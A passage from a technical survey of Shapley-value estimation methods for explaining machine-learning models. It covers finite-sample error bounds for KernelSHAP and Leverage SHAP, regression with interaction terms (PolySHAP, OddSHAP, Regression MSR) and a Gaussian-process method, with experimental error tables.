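Musco and Witter prove that, for an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, Leverage SHAP needs an expected number of evaluations of the order of

n·log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the resulting additive function over all coalitions is then at most (1 + ε) times the minimum. This minimum, written R below, is the error that remains with the exact Shapley values. The computation takes O(mn²) time, excluding the model calls.

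KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee for a finite number of evaluations when the paper was first submitted. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) has since provided one.

The proof has to rule out two problems that can make the regression inaccurate. The first is that the sampled Gram matrix can be far from the exact one, so that some change in the coefficients appears to have almost no effect on the fit. Leverage sampling prevents this because no selected pair can dominate after reweighting. A matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds how much a sum of independent random matrices differs from its mean, shows that n·log(n/δ) evaluations keep the sampled matrix within a factor of two of the exact one in every direction.

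Sampling can also leave a random imbalance in the errors, which pulls the estimate away from φ. In the full regression, the errors of the exact fit balance, so no change in the coefficients can reduce their weighted sum of squares. Musco and Witter show that the average squared size of the imbalance in a sample is at most nR/m. By Markov's inequality, the squared size exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so an evaluation count of order n/(εδ) makes it small enough. Since the sampled matrix is close to the exact one, a small imbalance can move the fitted values only a little, and the extra error is at most εR.

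Markov's inequality makes the dependence on δ poor, so reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% multiplies the second term by ten. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate how many evaluations a given model needs. The first-order formula is more informative. Under leverage sampling without pairing, it simplifies to nR/m, and the weighted squared error exceeds its minimum by a fraction of about (n − 1)/m on average. At m = 10n, that is slightly under 10%.

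Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, trace the logarithm in bounds of this kind to the coupon collector's problem. Independent draws have to cover every direction in which the coefficients can vary, and the last few directions take the longest to cover. Chen and Price also proved that any method for solving regressions in general needs at least on the order of d/ε targets, and gave a more complicated method that reaches this limit. Musco and Witter see no efficient way to run such methods on a matrix with 2ⁿ rows.

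Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the released code replaces the binomial counts with their expected values, rounded so that the total is exactly the budget, or one more if the budget is odd. The pairs are then no longer independent, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold anyway, and there is good reason to agree. Shimizu and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for samples with negative dependence, where including one row tends to make others less likely. Drawing a fixed number of coalitions without repeats has this property. Their theorem covers only single rows, so someone would still have to extend it to pairs.

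### From the regression error to the Shapley values

Users want accurate Shapley values, not a low regression error. In this regression, the two are closely related, because moving the coefficients away from φ raises the weighted squared error by exactly (n − 1)/n times the squared distance. Musco and Witter use this to show that an estimate that satisfies the guarantee also satisfies

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε·γ·‖φ‖²

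where φ̂ is the estimate and

γ = R / [ ((n − 1)/n) · Σ over i of (φᵢ − Δ/n)² ]

γ, the measure of fit introduced earlier, is the error left by the Shapley values divided by the error they remove relative to an equal split. It is zero for an additive game and grows as interactions make the additive fit worse or as the Shapley values get closer to one another. If all the Shapley values are equal, the denominator is zero and γ is undefined, so the latest revision of the paper excludes that case.

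Combining γ with the first-order formula gives a rough prediction that, without pairing, the relative squared error should average at most about γ(n − 1)/m. For the census income data (Adult), with 12 features, 120 evaluations and a median γ of 0.40, this is 0.037. Musco and Witter measured a median error of 0.027 for Leverage SHAP without pairing. With pairing, the median was 0.001, far below the prediction, because γ also includes the even part of the error, which pairing removes.

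In games constructed with different values of γ, the error in the Shapley values rose with γ for every regression method, while the regression error relative to its minimum stayed flat. This matches what the theorem and the inequality imply, so γ reflects a real difficulty and not just a weakness of the proof.

The bound limits the total error across features but not the percentage error of each one, which no efficient method could limit for every black box. Suppose v is zero for every coalition except possibly one, and we don't know which. The Shapley values are all zero only if there is no exception, and checking for one can take close to 2ⁿ evaluations.

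### The experiments

Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets with 4 to 101 features. The models were boosted ensembles of 100 trees with a depth of at most four. TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values for these models, even when n is large. The table shows the mean relative squared error over 100 runs with m = 10n.

| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
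|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.0326 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| California | 8 | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0592 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.0269 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

KernelSHAP here means the textbook version, with repeated draws and no pairing. On Iris, the budget covers all 16 coalitions, so the library and Leverage SHAP are both exact. On Communities, an estimate's typical distance from the true vector is about 34% of the true vector's length for KernelSHAP, 15% for the library and 12% for Leverage SHAP. (Musco and Witter gave the three errors on Communities as 0.12, 0.0233 and 0.0156 in the version published at ICLR 2025.) On every dataset, Leverage SHAP also had a lower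 mean error than the SHAP library's permutation method, which averages marginal contributions over random orders.

Across budgets from 5n to 160n, Leverage SHAP's error was on average half the library's, excluding cases where both were exact. The reduction varied widely by dataset, averaging about 75% on California, Diabetes and Adult but only 35% on the four datasets with at least 60 features.

Most of the reduction on the three smaller datasets has little to do with leverage scores. On all three, textbook KernelSHAP with pairing alone was more accurate than the library. One possible reason is that version 0.46.0 of the library doesn't evaluate the complements of coalitions with exactly half the features, which make up more of the sample when n is small. Avoiding repeats also helps, and on California it lowered the mean error of leverage sampling from 0.0006 to 0.0002.

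Comparing versions that differ in little besides their sampling probabilities isolates the effect of those probabilities. For large n, leverage sampling repeats coalitions so rarely that the repeats make almost no difference. The table shows how much the mean squared error falls when the leverage distribution replaces KernelSHAP's, next to the first-order prediction for a model with a single two-way interaction.

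| Dataset | Features | Predicted, without pairing | Measured, without pairing | Measured, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 60 | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| Independent | 60 | 38% | 40% | 38% |
| NHANES | 79 | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| Communities | 101 | 43% | 43% | 47% |

The agreement is close, although the real models have many interactions. With pairing, the same comparison gives reductions of 12% on California, 4% on Diabetes and 25% on Adult. So leverage sampling is worth using mainly when there are dozens of features. Pairing matters more, because it cut the error of Leverage SHAP to about a quarter or less in every setting of the sample-size experiment.

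These experiments used the code with fixed counts. The version with binomial counts, which is closer to the theorem, performed about equally well, with a mean error of 0.0140 on Communities. However, all eight models are shallow tree ensembles whose interactions involve at most four features. The results may differ for models whose additive fit is worst near the empty or full coalition.

Musco and Witter also added independent random noise to each v(S), with standard deviations from 0.0005 to 1. Such noise arises when an implementation estimates each v(S) from a fresh sample of background rows. Leverage SHAP remained more accurate than the library up to a standard deviation of 0.1 on every dataset where the budget did not cover all the coalitions. At 0.5 and above, neither was consistently better. The advantage disappears because independent noise adds the same amount to the average squared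 error at every coalition size, and under the first-order formula, both distributions are equally accurate when the errors are equal at every size.

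## What has been proved about KernelSHAP and its other variants?

KernelSHAP had no guarantee for a finite number of evaluations until 2025, eight years after its introduction, when Chen and colleagues proved one. Their framework covers twelve estimators, including KernelSHAP. Covert and Lee had already proved that KernelSHAP is consistent, but consistency does not bound the error at a particular number of evaluations, such as m = 2,000, and Musco and Witter's 2024 guarantee is for Leverage SHAP.

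For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, guarantees of this kind give a number of evaluations that ensures the distance ‖φ̂ − φ‖ between the estimated and true Shapley values is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Twelve estimators from three choices

The first choice is the probability of drawing each coalition size, and Chen and colleagues consider three distributions for this. The second is whether to sample with or without replacement, and the third is how to turn the sampled values into estimates.

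All twelve estimators compute each Shapley value as an equal share, Δ/n, plus a deviation. Least-squares estimators, such as KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, find the deviations by solving the regression on the sampled coalitions. The matrix-vector method instead uses the exact Gram matrix. The deviations then equal a known matrix times the vector of all 2ⁿ − 2 coalition values, and the method estimates this product from the sampled values. Unbiased KernelSHAP is the matrix-vector method with coalitions drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel.

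With any matrix-vector estimator, such as unbiased KernelSHAP, one can subtract a constant λ from a coalition's value for each feature it contains. This lowers every Shapley value by λ, so the deviations don't change. Covert and Lee's version uses λ = 0. Chen and colleagues got better results overall with λ = Δ/n. In the three-feature game, that choice lowers the expected squared error from 273/m to 129/m, compared with about 87/m for KernelSHAP. *Adalina* proves that one can subtract any function of coalition size. Subtracting the average value at each size would lower the error in this game to 54/m, but in practice those averages have to be estimated.

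### The bounds

Both bounds use the sum in the first-order error formula from the previous section. For any function g of coalitions, let

V(g) = Σ over sizes s of [ n / (s(n − s)·p(s)) ] · (average of g(S)² at size s)

where p(s) is again the probability of drawing size s. With the error e of the exact additive fit as g, V(e)/m is that formula. To keep the second bound short, assume that v(∅) = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is within ε of the Shapley values with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of independent draws is of the order of

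- V(e)/(δε²) + η·log(n/δ) for least squares,
- V(v − λs)/(δε²) for the matrix-vector method.

Here η is the maximum leverage from the previous section. The term η·log(n/δ) is the number of draws that is enough to make the sampled Gram matrix a reliable substitute for the exact one. It doesn't depend on the model or ε. If the model is additive, V(e) is zero and only this term remains.

The matrix-vector method needs no minimum number of samples because it never inverts a sampled matrix. However, its error depends on the size of v − λs, which is usually much larger than the error of the additive fit.

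Sampling without replacement has bounds of the same order, but they apply to the expected number of evaluations because the actual number is random. The proofs assume that coalitions enter the sample independently, but the paper's code draws them in complementary pairs. The theorem also does not cover the SHAP library's mixture of enumeration and random draws.

### Which distribution is best?

The table compares the three distributions for least squares with 100 features: the kernel's, the leverage distribution, and the one halfway between them, whose size probabilities are proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). The last three columns give the number of draws needed, relative to leverage sampling, for the same first-order error.

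| Distribution | Maximum leverage η | Fit errs only at sizes 1 and 99 | Fit errs equally at all sizes | Fit errs only at size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 142 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.44 |
| Kernel | 259 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.61 |

For any n, the kernel's distribution is at most a factor of order log n worse than leverage sampling, and can be a factor of order n/log n better. The intermediate distribution is at most a factor of about π/2 worse than leverage sampling, and can be a factor of order √n better.

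Chen and colleagues constructed a game that reaches these extremes. Each feature adds the same amount χ, and coalitions with only a few features present or only a few missing get a surplus proportional to (s/n)², where s is the number of features present and n is the total. In the simplest version, only coalitions with one feature present or one missing get the surplus. With 100 features and a constant of proportionality of 1, the surplus is 0.0001 for one feature and 0.98 for 99. All the Shapley values equal χ, so the additive fit is wrong only for coalitions with a surplus, and nearly all of the error comes from those missing one feature. Leverage sampling draws such a coalition 1.0% of the time, the intermediate distribution 3.5% and the kernel's distribution 9.8%. Leverage sampling therefore needs about 3.5 times as many draws as the intermediate distribution and 9.7 times as many as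 the kernel's.

*Adalina* reverses this result, stating that the intermediate distribution does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of √n, which the π/2 limit rules out. The actual result doesn't conflict with *Adalina*'s preference for the intermediate distribution, because *Adalina* compares the distributions on the worst bounded game for each, while the constructed game is a single case that suits the kernel's distribution. Its own explanation is that its bound is for games whose values stay bounded as n grows, while the constructed game's values grow with n. But this growth isn't essential, since setting χ to zero keeps the values bounded and leaves the comparison unchanged.

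### Adalina's bound and its memory limit

If |v(S)| never exceeds C, V(v) is at most C² times a factor that depends only on the distribution. This factor grows as n·log n for the kernel's distribution and the leverage distribution, but only as n for the intermediate one. *Adalina* proves that the intermediate distribution is the unique optimum in this worst case. With 100 features, its advantage is 21%.

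With the intermediate distribution and λ = 0, the matrix-vector method needs at most

(4nDC²/ε²) · log(2/δ)

evaluations, where D is the square of the sum of 1/√(s(n − s)) over all sizes, and is always less than π². Earlier proofs for methods of this kind either bounded each feature's error separately, which added a factor of log n, or depended on 1/δ. *Adalina* applies a concentration inequality to the whole error vector, which avoids both. Reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% now takes 1.8 times as many evaluations instead of ten times.

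The Adalina algorithm also subtracts a constant from v, which it learns from the same draws:

1. Draw a coalition S from the intermediate distribution and evaluate v(S).
2. Form a vector z with the entry 1/(s·p(s)) for each feature in S and −1/((n − s)·p(s)) for each of the others.
3. Update the running averages of v(S)·z, z and v(S).
4. After the last draw, subtract the average of v(S) times the average of z from the average of v(S)·z, then add Δ/n to every entry.

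Under the intermediate distribution, z has the same length for every coalition, so the subtracted constant affects the expected squared error only through the average of (v(S) − constant)². The best constant is therefore the average of v(S) over the distribution from which coalitions are drawn. Estimating this constant adds at most 6nDC²/(m(m − 1)) to the expected squared error, which soon becomes negligible as m grows. Pairing makes subtracting a constant unnecessary because the odd component already averages to zero.

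Adalina stores two vectors of length n and one number, while least squares usually stores an n × n matrix. At eight bytes per entry, that matrix takes 75 megabytes for 3,072 features and 80 gigabytes for 100,000, so the saving matters mainly for very large games, such as those whose players are training examples instead of features.

In tests on boosted trees with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina performed consistently well for semivalues other than the Shapley value, but for the Shapley value, unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly more accurate. The paper suggests that subtracting λs can match v more closely than subtracting a constant. This is plausible because a model's output often moves steadily from v(∅) to v(N) as features are added. The comparison included only methods with linear memory, so it left out KernelSHAP's own regression.

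### When the first-order formula becomes reliable

Chen and colleagues' bound gives the order of the error but not its size. Liu and colleagues instead ask how many draws it takes before V(e)/m is a good approximation to KernelSHAP's expected squared error. For large enough m, the average squared length of the remainder in their expansion is at most of the order of

- C²·n²·log⁴n/m² for KernelSHAP,
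- C²·n²·log²n/m² for Leverage SHAP.

If V(e) grows in proportion to n, the first-order part is of the order of n/m. This gives the thresholds from earlier sections, of the order of n·log⁴n evaluations for KernelSHAP and n·log²n for Leverage SHAP. Reaching these thresholds makes the formula accurate but doesn't guarantee that the estimate reaches a chosen accuracy. With 100 features, the thresholds are about 45,000 and 2,100, before multiplying by unknown constants. The 21-fold difference probably comes more from the proof than from the methods, since their maximum leverages differ by a factor of only 2.6.

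Besides bounded values and a small ridge penalty, the result assumes independent, unpaired draws and exact values of v(S). It covers each Shapley value's deviation from the average, which is enough because the efficiency constraint fixes the average. The most restrictive assumption is that V(e) grows with n. It fails for nearly additive models, on which KernelSHAP is most accurate, because the first-order part is then tiny and the bound on the remainder does not shrink with it.

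### Tests on tabular data and images

Chen and colleagues tested their estimators on the eight datasets from Musco and Witter's experiments, with boosted trees of depth up to ten. Least squares was generally the most accurate, and the matrix-vector method the least accurate. On Communities, with 101 features and 16,384 evaluations, the median relative squared error was 0.0000078 for least squares with leverage sampling and 0.0117 for the matrix-vector method.

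For least squares with replacement on the same dataset, the error was 40% lower with leverage sampling than with the kernel's distribution, and 33% lower with the intermediate distribution. The first-order formula predicts reductions of 43% and 35% for a model with a single two-way interaction. So for tree models like these, leverage sampling is slightly better than the intermediate distribution, despite the result for the constructed game.

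One result looks wrong. On the 60-feature Correlated dataset, sampling without replacement raised the error of least squares with leverage sampling from 0.000028 to 0.00077. Only about 3% of the draws with replacement were repeats on this dataset, so avoiding repeats cannot explain a 27-fold increase. A problem in the implementation is more likely.

The image experiments used random forests on MNIST digits with 64 pixels and on CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 inputs. The table gives the mean relative squared error over ten images.

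| Dataset | Evaluations | Matrix-vector | Least squares | SHAP library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 0.153 | 0.0202 | 0.0303 |
| MNIST | 100,000 | 0.000802 | 0.0000669 | 0.0000917 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 61.3 | 1.21 | 1,800,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 2.93 | 6.60 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.572 |

On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 evaluations or fewer, every method did worse than estimating zero for every feature, which would give an error of 1. The error of least squares rose between 500 and 10,000 evaluations, probably because 10,000 evaluations in pairs give only 5,000 constraints for 3,071 free coefficients, which leaves the sampled matrix unreliable.

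With 100,000 evaluations on CIFAR-10, least squares took 3,030 seconds and the matrix-vector method took 319 seconds, with nearly the same error. The matrix-vector method can therefore be the better choice when there are thousands of features and the model is fast. Chen and colleagues also added pixels in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the prediction recovered. With this many evaluations, the SHAP library scored highest on that test despite having the largest error, so such tests are a poor substitute for comparing estimates with exact Shapley values.

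### What no bound can promise

Like Leverage SHAP's guarantee, all these bounds limit the total error, not the percentage error of each Shapley value. The previous section's game with one hidden coalition shows how many evaluations a percentage guarantee would need. Suppose the game has 30 features and v is 0 everywhere, except that one unknown coalition of 15 features may have value 1. There are about 155 million coalitions of that size, so a method that makes a million evaluations would find the hidden one less than 1% of the time.

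If there is no exception, every Shapley value is zero, and a percentage guarantee requires an estimate of exactly zero. If there is an exception but the method misses it, its evaluations give the same results as before, so it again estimates zero, which is now a 100% error. A method needs at least 140 million evaluations to be right with 95% probability in both cases.

Each Shapley value in this game is ±4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the absolute error is negligible and guarantees on the total error remain possible. Musco and Witter's bound relative to the length of φ also holds, but it is too loose to be useful at realistic budgets because their measure of fit, γ, is about 155 million here.

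Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem when a feature raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others. Suppose the estimate of a feature's Shapley value has a standard deviation of 1/√m after m draws. Reducing this to 10% of the true value takes 10,000 draws if the value is 0.1, and a million if it is 0.01.

The bounds are also of little help in choosing a budget. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cannot be calculated by users, because V depends on the values of all the coalitions. *Adalina*'s bounds have explicit constants and require only n, C, ε and δ, but they have to cover the worst possible model. If a model has 30 features and outputs a probability, subtracting 0.5 from the output gives C = 0.5. The bounds then guarantee a total error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability after about 75,000 evaluations for the version without a learned constant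 and 800,000 for Adalina itself. The SHAP library's default is 2,108 evaluations, and KernelSHAP could give the exact answer with 29 if the model were additive.

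## Does fitting more than an additive function give better estimates?

KernelSHAP's error comes from the part of v that an additive function cannot fit. A function that also represents interactions leaves less of v unfitted, so it may give better estimates from the same coalition evaluations, as long as its own Shapley values are cheap to compute. Additivity makes this possible, because for any function h

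φ(v) = φ(h) + φ(v − h)

In the three-feature game, let h include everything except the three-way interaction. The Shapley values of h are (9, 6, 0). The leftover game v − h is worth 3 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so it adds 1 to each feature's Shapley value, which gives the correct values of (10, 7, 1).

An estimator that returns φ(h) and ignores the leftover game v − h can stay wrong however many coalitions it evaluates. Some methods avoid this by fitting h so that φ(v − h) is zero once the sample includes every coalition. Others estimate φ(v − h) from the sample, or use a function flexible enough to match v at every coalition they evaluate.

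### Polynomials with a fixed list of terms

PolySHAP adds terms for sets of features to KernelSHAP's regression. The term for a set T adds its coefficient β_T to the value of every coalition that contains all of T. The regression weights stay the same, and all the coefficients together must sum to Δ. The members of T then share its coefficient equally, so with |T| as the number of features in T,

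φᵢ = Σ over all terms T that contain i of β_T / |T|

Suppose we fit the three-feature game with an additive function plus one term for the pair {1, 2}. The best fit over all coalitions has coefficients of 5.5, 2.5 and 1 for the single features and 9 for the pair. Splitting the 9 equally between features 1 and 2 gives (10, 7, 1), which are the exact Shapley values even though the fit has no three-way interaction term.

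Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that this works for any list of extra terms. Least squares finds the function closest to v in a given space, and PolySHAP's space includes the additive functions. The additive function closest to the fitted polynomial is therefore also the one closest to v, so the polynomial and v have the same Shapley values. PolySHAP is thus consistent but, like KernelSHAP, not unbiased.

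The extra term lowers the sum of squared errors over the six coalitions from 87 to 6. The first-order error formula still holds with the errors of the richer fit in place of e(S), so the expected squared error of the Shapley values falls from 87/m to 6/m. But pairing alone lowers it to 3/m. Paired KernelSHAP already accounts for every two-way interaction, so extra terms improve its estimates only if they are of third order or higher.

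The main experiments covered 15 games, each with 8 to 101 features and 30 predictions. The models were random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images and text. The table shows the factor by which adding all terms of up to three features to a paired regression reduced the mean squared error. The baseline sampled coalitions the same way Leverage SHAP does.

| Game | Features | Evaluations | Error reduced by a factor of |
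|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 12 | 1,140 | 50 |
| Forest fires | 13 | 1,988 | 11,000 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 14 | 1,590 | 2.8 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 4,156 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4,749 | 1.7 |

The very large gain on forest fires suggests that this model has almost no interactions beyond the fourth order, since pairing already handles the fourth. The gain was much smaller for the neural networks. In games with 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small share of the third-order terms, and the improvement was modest. Other methods also ranked the features in these games more accurately than PolySHAP.

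With d coefficients, the regression takes time of order md² + d³, and computing the Shapley values from the coefficients takes only order nd. The model calls took far longer than the regression for a vision transformer, but the regression can take most of the time when the model is fast and has many features. A full third-order fit has 469 coefficients with 14 features, 4,525 with 30 and 171,801 with 101. With 101 features, the Gram matrix alone would take 236 gigabytes of memory.

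### Letting a tree model choose the terms

Most of those thousands of terms are probably close to zero, so a method that finds the important ones could fit a much shorter list. OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose, does this in three steps:

1. Evaluate m coalitions in complementary pairs and fit boosted decision trees to the values.
2. Write the tree model as a weighted sum of parity functions and select those with the largest coefficients, considering only sets with an odd number of features.
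3. Fit the odd component of v by least squares, using the selected functions and one for each single feature.

The selected sets can have any odd size, so a strong five-way interaction can enter the regression without the thousands of weaker ones. If β_T is now the coefficient of the parity function for T, the Shapley values are

φᵢ = −2 · Σ over the selected sets T that contain i of β_T / |T|

The factor of −2 appears because the parity function of a single feature falls from 1 to −1 when that feature joins the coalition.

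In the regression, the trees affect only the choice of terms. Any list that includes all the single features gives exact Shapley values once the sample is complete, so OddSHAP is consistent even if the trees fit v badly, but it is not unbiased. By default, it uses one coefficient for every ten evaluations. If the budget is below 10n, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, with no correction for what the trees miss.

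The main comparison used about 100n evaluations for each of 30 predictions per game. The tabular models were boosted trees with 50 background rows.

| Game | Features | Evaluations | Error relative to Leverage SHAP, reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 1,440 | 1.7 |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 670 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1,705 | 2.7 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 7.6 |
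| Independent | 60 | 5,521 | 16 |
| Correlated | 60 | 5,521 | 4.0 |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 11 |
| Communities | 101 | 11,126 | 5.8 |

Unlike PolySHAP, OddSHAP kept a large advantage in the games with 60 or more features. The six tabular games may favour it, since it uses trees to select terms and the models in those games also consist of trees. Its gains were smallest on the two neural networks.

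The number of coefficients grows with the budget m, so the regression time grows as m³. Doubling the budget makes the regression take eight times as long. Above 10,000 evaluations, the regression took up nearly all of OddSHAP's own running time, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend limiting the number of terms for such budgets.

### Correcting whatever the fit misses

Regression MSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, can use the trees themselves as h. The function needs no special form, because the method also estimates the Shapley values of v − h:

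φ̂ᵢ = φᵢ(h) + average over the draws of γᵢ(S) · ( v(S) − h(S) )

As before, γᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in Shapley's formula divided by the probability of drawing S. The better h fits v, the lower the variance.

The correction is unbiased only if its coalitions were not used to fit h, so the method uses cross-fitting. It divides the sample into ten groups, fits h to nine of them, computes the correction on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. The average of the ten estimates is unbiased and consistent, and a poor fit increases only its variance.

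Sampling without replacement complicates the correction. Trees fit the coalitions they were trained on more closely than new ones, so errors on the held-out group are a poor guide to the errors on the training coalitions. The implementation counts the training errors exactly and uses the held-out errors only to estimate the errors on unevaluated coalitions.

A faster version fits h once and corrects it on the same coalitions. If h is additive, the correction is zero and the result is Leverage SHAP. If h is fitted with trees, its errors on the training coalitions are too small, which leaves the estimate too close to φ(h). With trees, this version ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster than cross-fitting, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large.

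Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, using 40n evaluations and a single baseline. They explained neural networks for datasets with fewer than 30 features and random forests for the others. The table shows mean relative squared errors in millionths. "Tree MSR" is Regression MSR with boosted trees from the XGBoost library.

| Dataset | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP | Tree MSR |
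|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,570 | 543 | 17.4 |
| Forest fires | 69.5 | 78.7 | 29.4 |
| Real estate | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Bike sharing | 2,810 | 1,910 | 620 |
| Breast cancer | 2,300 | 973 | 314 |
| Independent | 150 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| NHANES | 13.1 | 9.29 | 0.033 |
| Communities | 91.5 | 64.5 | 25.8 |

Tree MSR's average error across the datasets was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. The improvement over Leverage SHAP ranged from 279-fold on NHANES to none on real estate, where every method was almost exact. The Adult result is the most persuasive, because trees reduced the error 31-fold even though the model being explained was a neural network.

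The additive version of Regression MSR uses cross-fitting to remove the bias. Its error was 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's on average, but lower on three of the eight datasets. Removing the bias with unbiased KernelSHAP increases the error far more, so cross-fitting is the better method.

### A Gaussian process that also chooses the coalitions

The methods so far choose coalitions at random, with probabilities that depend only on size. If only five of 100 features matter, these methods still use most of their evaluations on differences among the other 95. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the values already observed to decide which coalitions to evaluate next.

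ShapleyOG models v as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which any set of values has a joint normal distribution. The covariance between the values of two coalitions S and T is

k(S, T) = σ² · Π over the features j in exactly one of S and T of rⱼ

where σ² and the factors rⱼ, each between 0 and 1, are fitted to the data. Coalitions with similar members therefore have similar expected values. If rⱼ is close to 1, adding or removing feature j hardly changes the value. This covariance allows interactions of every order, so the user doesn't need to choose a list of terms.

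After some evaluations, the mean function of the process passes through the observed values and estimates the others. The Shapley values of this mean function are the estimate. They take little computation because the function is a weighted sum of products over features, so each Shapley value reduces to a one-dimensional integral of a polynomial. A standard integration rule computes this integral exactly from n/2 points, rounded up. The process also provides a covariance matrix for the Shapley values, which gives error bars, but these are only as reliable as the assumed form of k.

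As in OddSHAP, only the odd component affects the Shapley values. Rundel and colleagues restrict the process to odd functions by replacing the covariance with (k(S, T) − k(S, T′))/2, where T′ is the complement of T. They prove that when evaluations are paired and σ² and rⱼ are fixed, this halves the number of observations without changing the distribution of the Shapley values.

ShapleyOG starts with the empty and full coalitions, all single features and their complements. It then repeatedly evaluates whichever of about 5,000 candidate pairs is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It refits σ² and the rⱼ each time the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. The estimate is consistent when the values contain no noise, because the mean function equals v once every coalition has been evaluated. It is not guaranteed to be unbiased, because the assumed distribution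 influences the estimate until then.

The experiments used 15 games with 13 to 111 features, 30 runs each, and budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget, ahead of KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP. It needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, the next best, for the same accuracy.

ShapleyOG needs extra computation between evaluations. This took less than a minute in total for 1,024 evaluations, even with 111 features, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations in the larger games. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG was the most accurate for the same total time when each took 0.1 seconds or more. An earlier version of the method, ShaplEIG, needed 18 hours for 2,048 evaluations on Communities, compared with less than a minute for ShapleyOG.

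### When a richer fit makes the estimate worse

Every extra term reduces the error of the best possible fit but adds a coefficient to estimate from the sample. Musco and Witter's guarantee for leverage sampling extends to PolySHAP with the number of coefficients in place of n, so the number of evaluations needed to get close to the best fit grows at least in proportion to the number of coefficients.

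Adding all two-way terms can increase the error when the sample is barely large enough to fit them. On the NHANES dataset, which has 79 features, a fit with all two-way terms has 3,160 coefficients. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco fitted it to 3,174 unpaired evaluations, and its mean squared error was 20 times KernelSHAP's. With so few spare observations, the fit reproduces nearly every sampled value, so the interactions it cannot represent distort its coefficients. With only half of the two-way terms, the error was 2.4 times smaller than KernelSHAP's.

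With pairing, a complete third-order fit needs at least n + C(n, 3) − 1 pairs. At two evaluations per pair, that is 754 evaluations with 14 features, 8,178 with 30 and 333,500 with 101. In the breast cancer game, 4,749 evaluations were too few for a unique solution, which may explain the small gain. Using half of the third-order terms raised the error to 3.6 times KernelSHAP's. This smaller fit had about 2,060 odd coefficients and 2,370 pairs, so it probably had the same problem as the NHANES fit.

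OddSHAP guards against this by using ten evaluations per coefficient. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 coefficients, its error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's in the games reported. Much of the gain disappeared with two evaluations per coefficient, when there are as many coefficients as pairs of evaluations.

Even with a large sample, fitting interactions doesn't help if the model's interactions don't have the form the method assumes. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also tested a method based on fractional factorial designs, which fixes its coalitions in advance and assumes no interactions among five or more features. Its error was 50 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the breast cancer trees, but 21 times higher on DistilBERT and 15 times higher on the vision transformer. The difference arises because, by the researchers' estimates, interactions beyond the fifth order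 were negligible in the tree models but substantial in both neural networks. Third-order PolySHAP did no better than Leverage SHAP on these two networks at about 100n evaluations.

Fitting trees sometimes gives worse estimates than fitting an additive function. In the same experiments, the error of Regression MSR was three times that of Leverage SHAP on the Correlated dataset and nine times on the breast cancer dataset. One likely reason is that trees need many splits to approximate a sum of small effects from dozens of features, while an additive function needs one coefficient for each. Witter and colleagues also found that Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP when the budget is small.

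ShapleyOG did less well on some small games. On the forest fires game, which has 13 features, its average rank among the seven methods was between 3.1 and 3.4 at every budget. Rundel and colleagues don't know which properties of a game cause this.

Users can compare candidate fits on their own model by holding out some of the evaluated pairs and checking how well each fit predicts the odd component on those pairs. This requires no extra model calls.

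## How many evaluations does an accurate estimate need?

The number of evaluations depends on the kind of accuracy the user needs. Someone charting the attributions needs a small average error, someone ranking the features needs a stable order, and a lender who must give the main reasons for refusing a loan needs the top few features to be correct.

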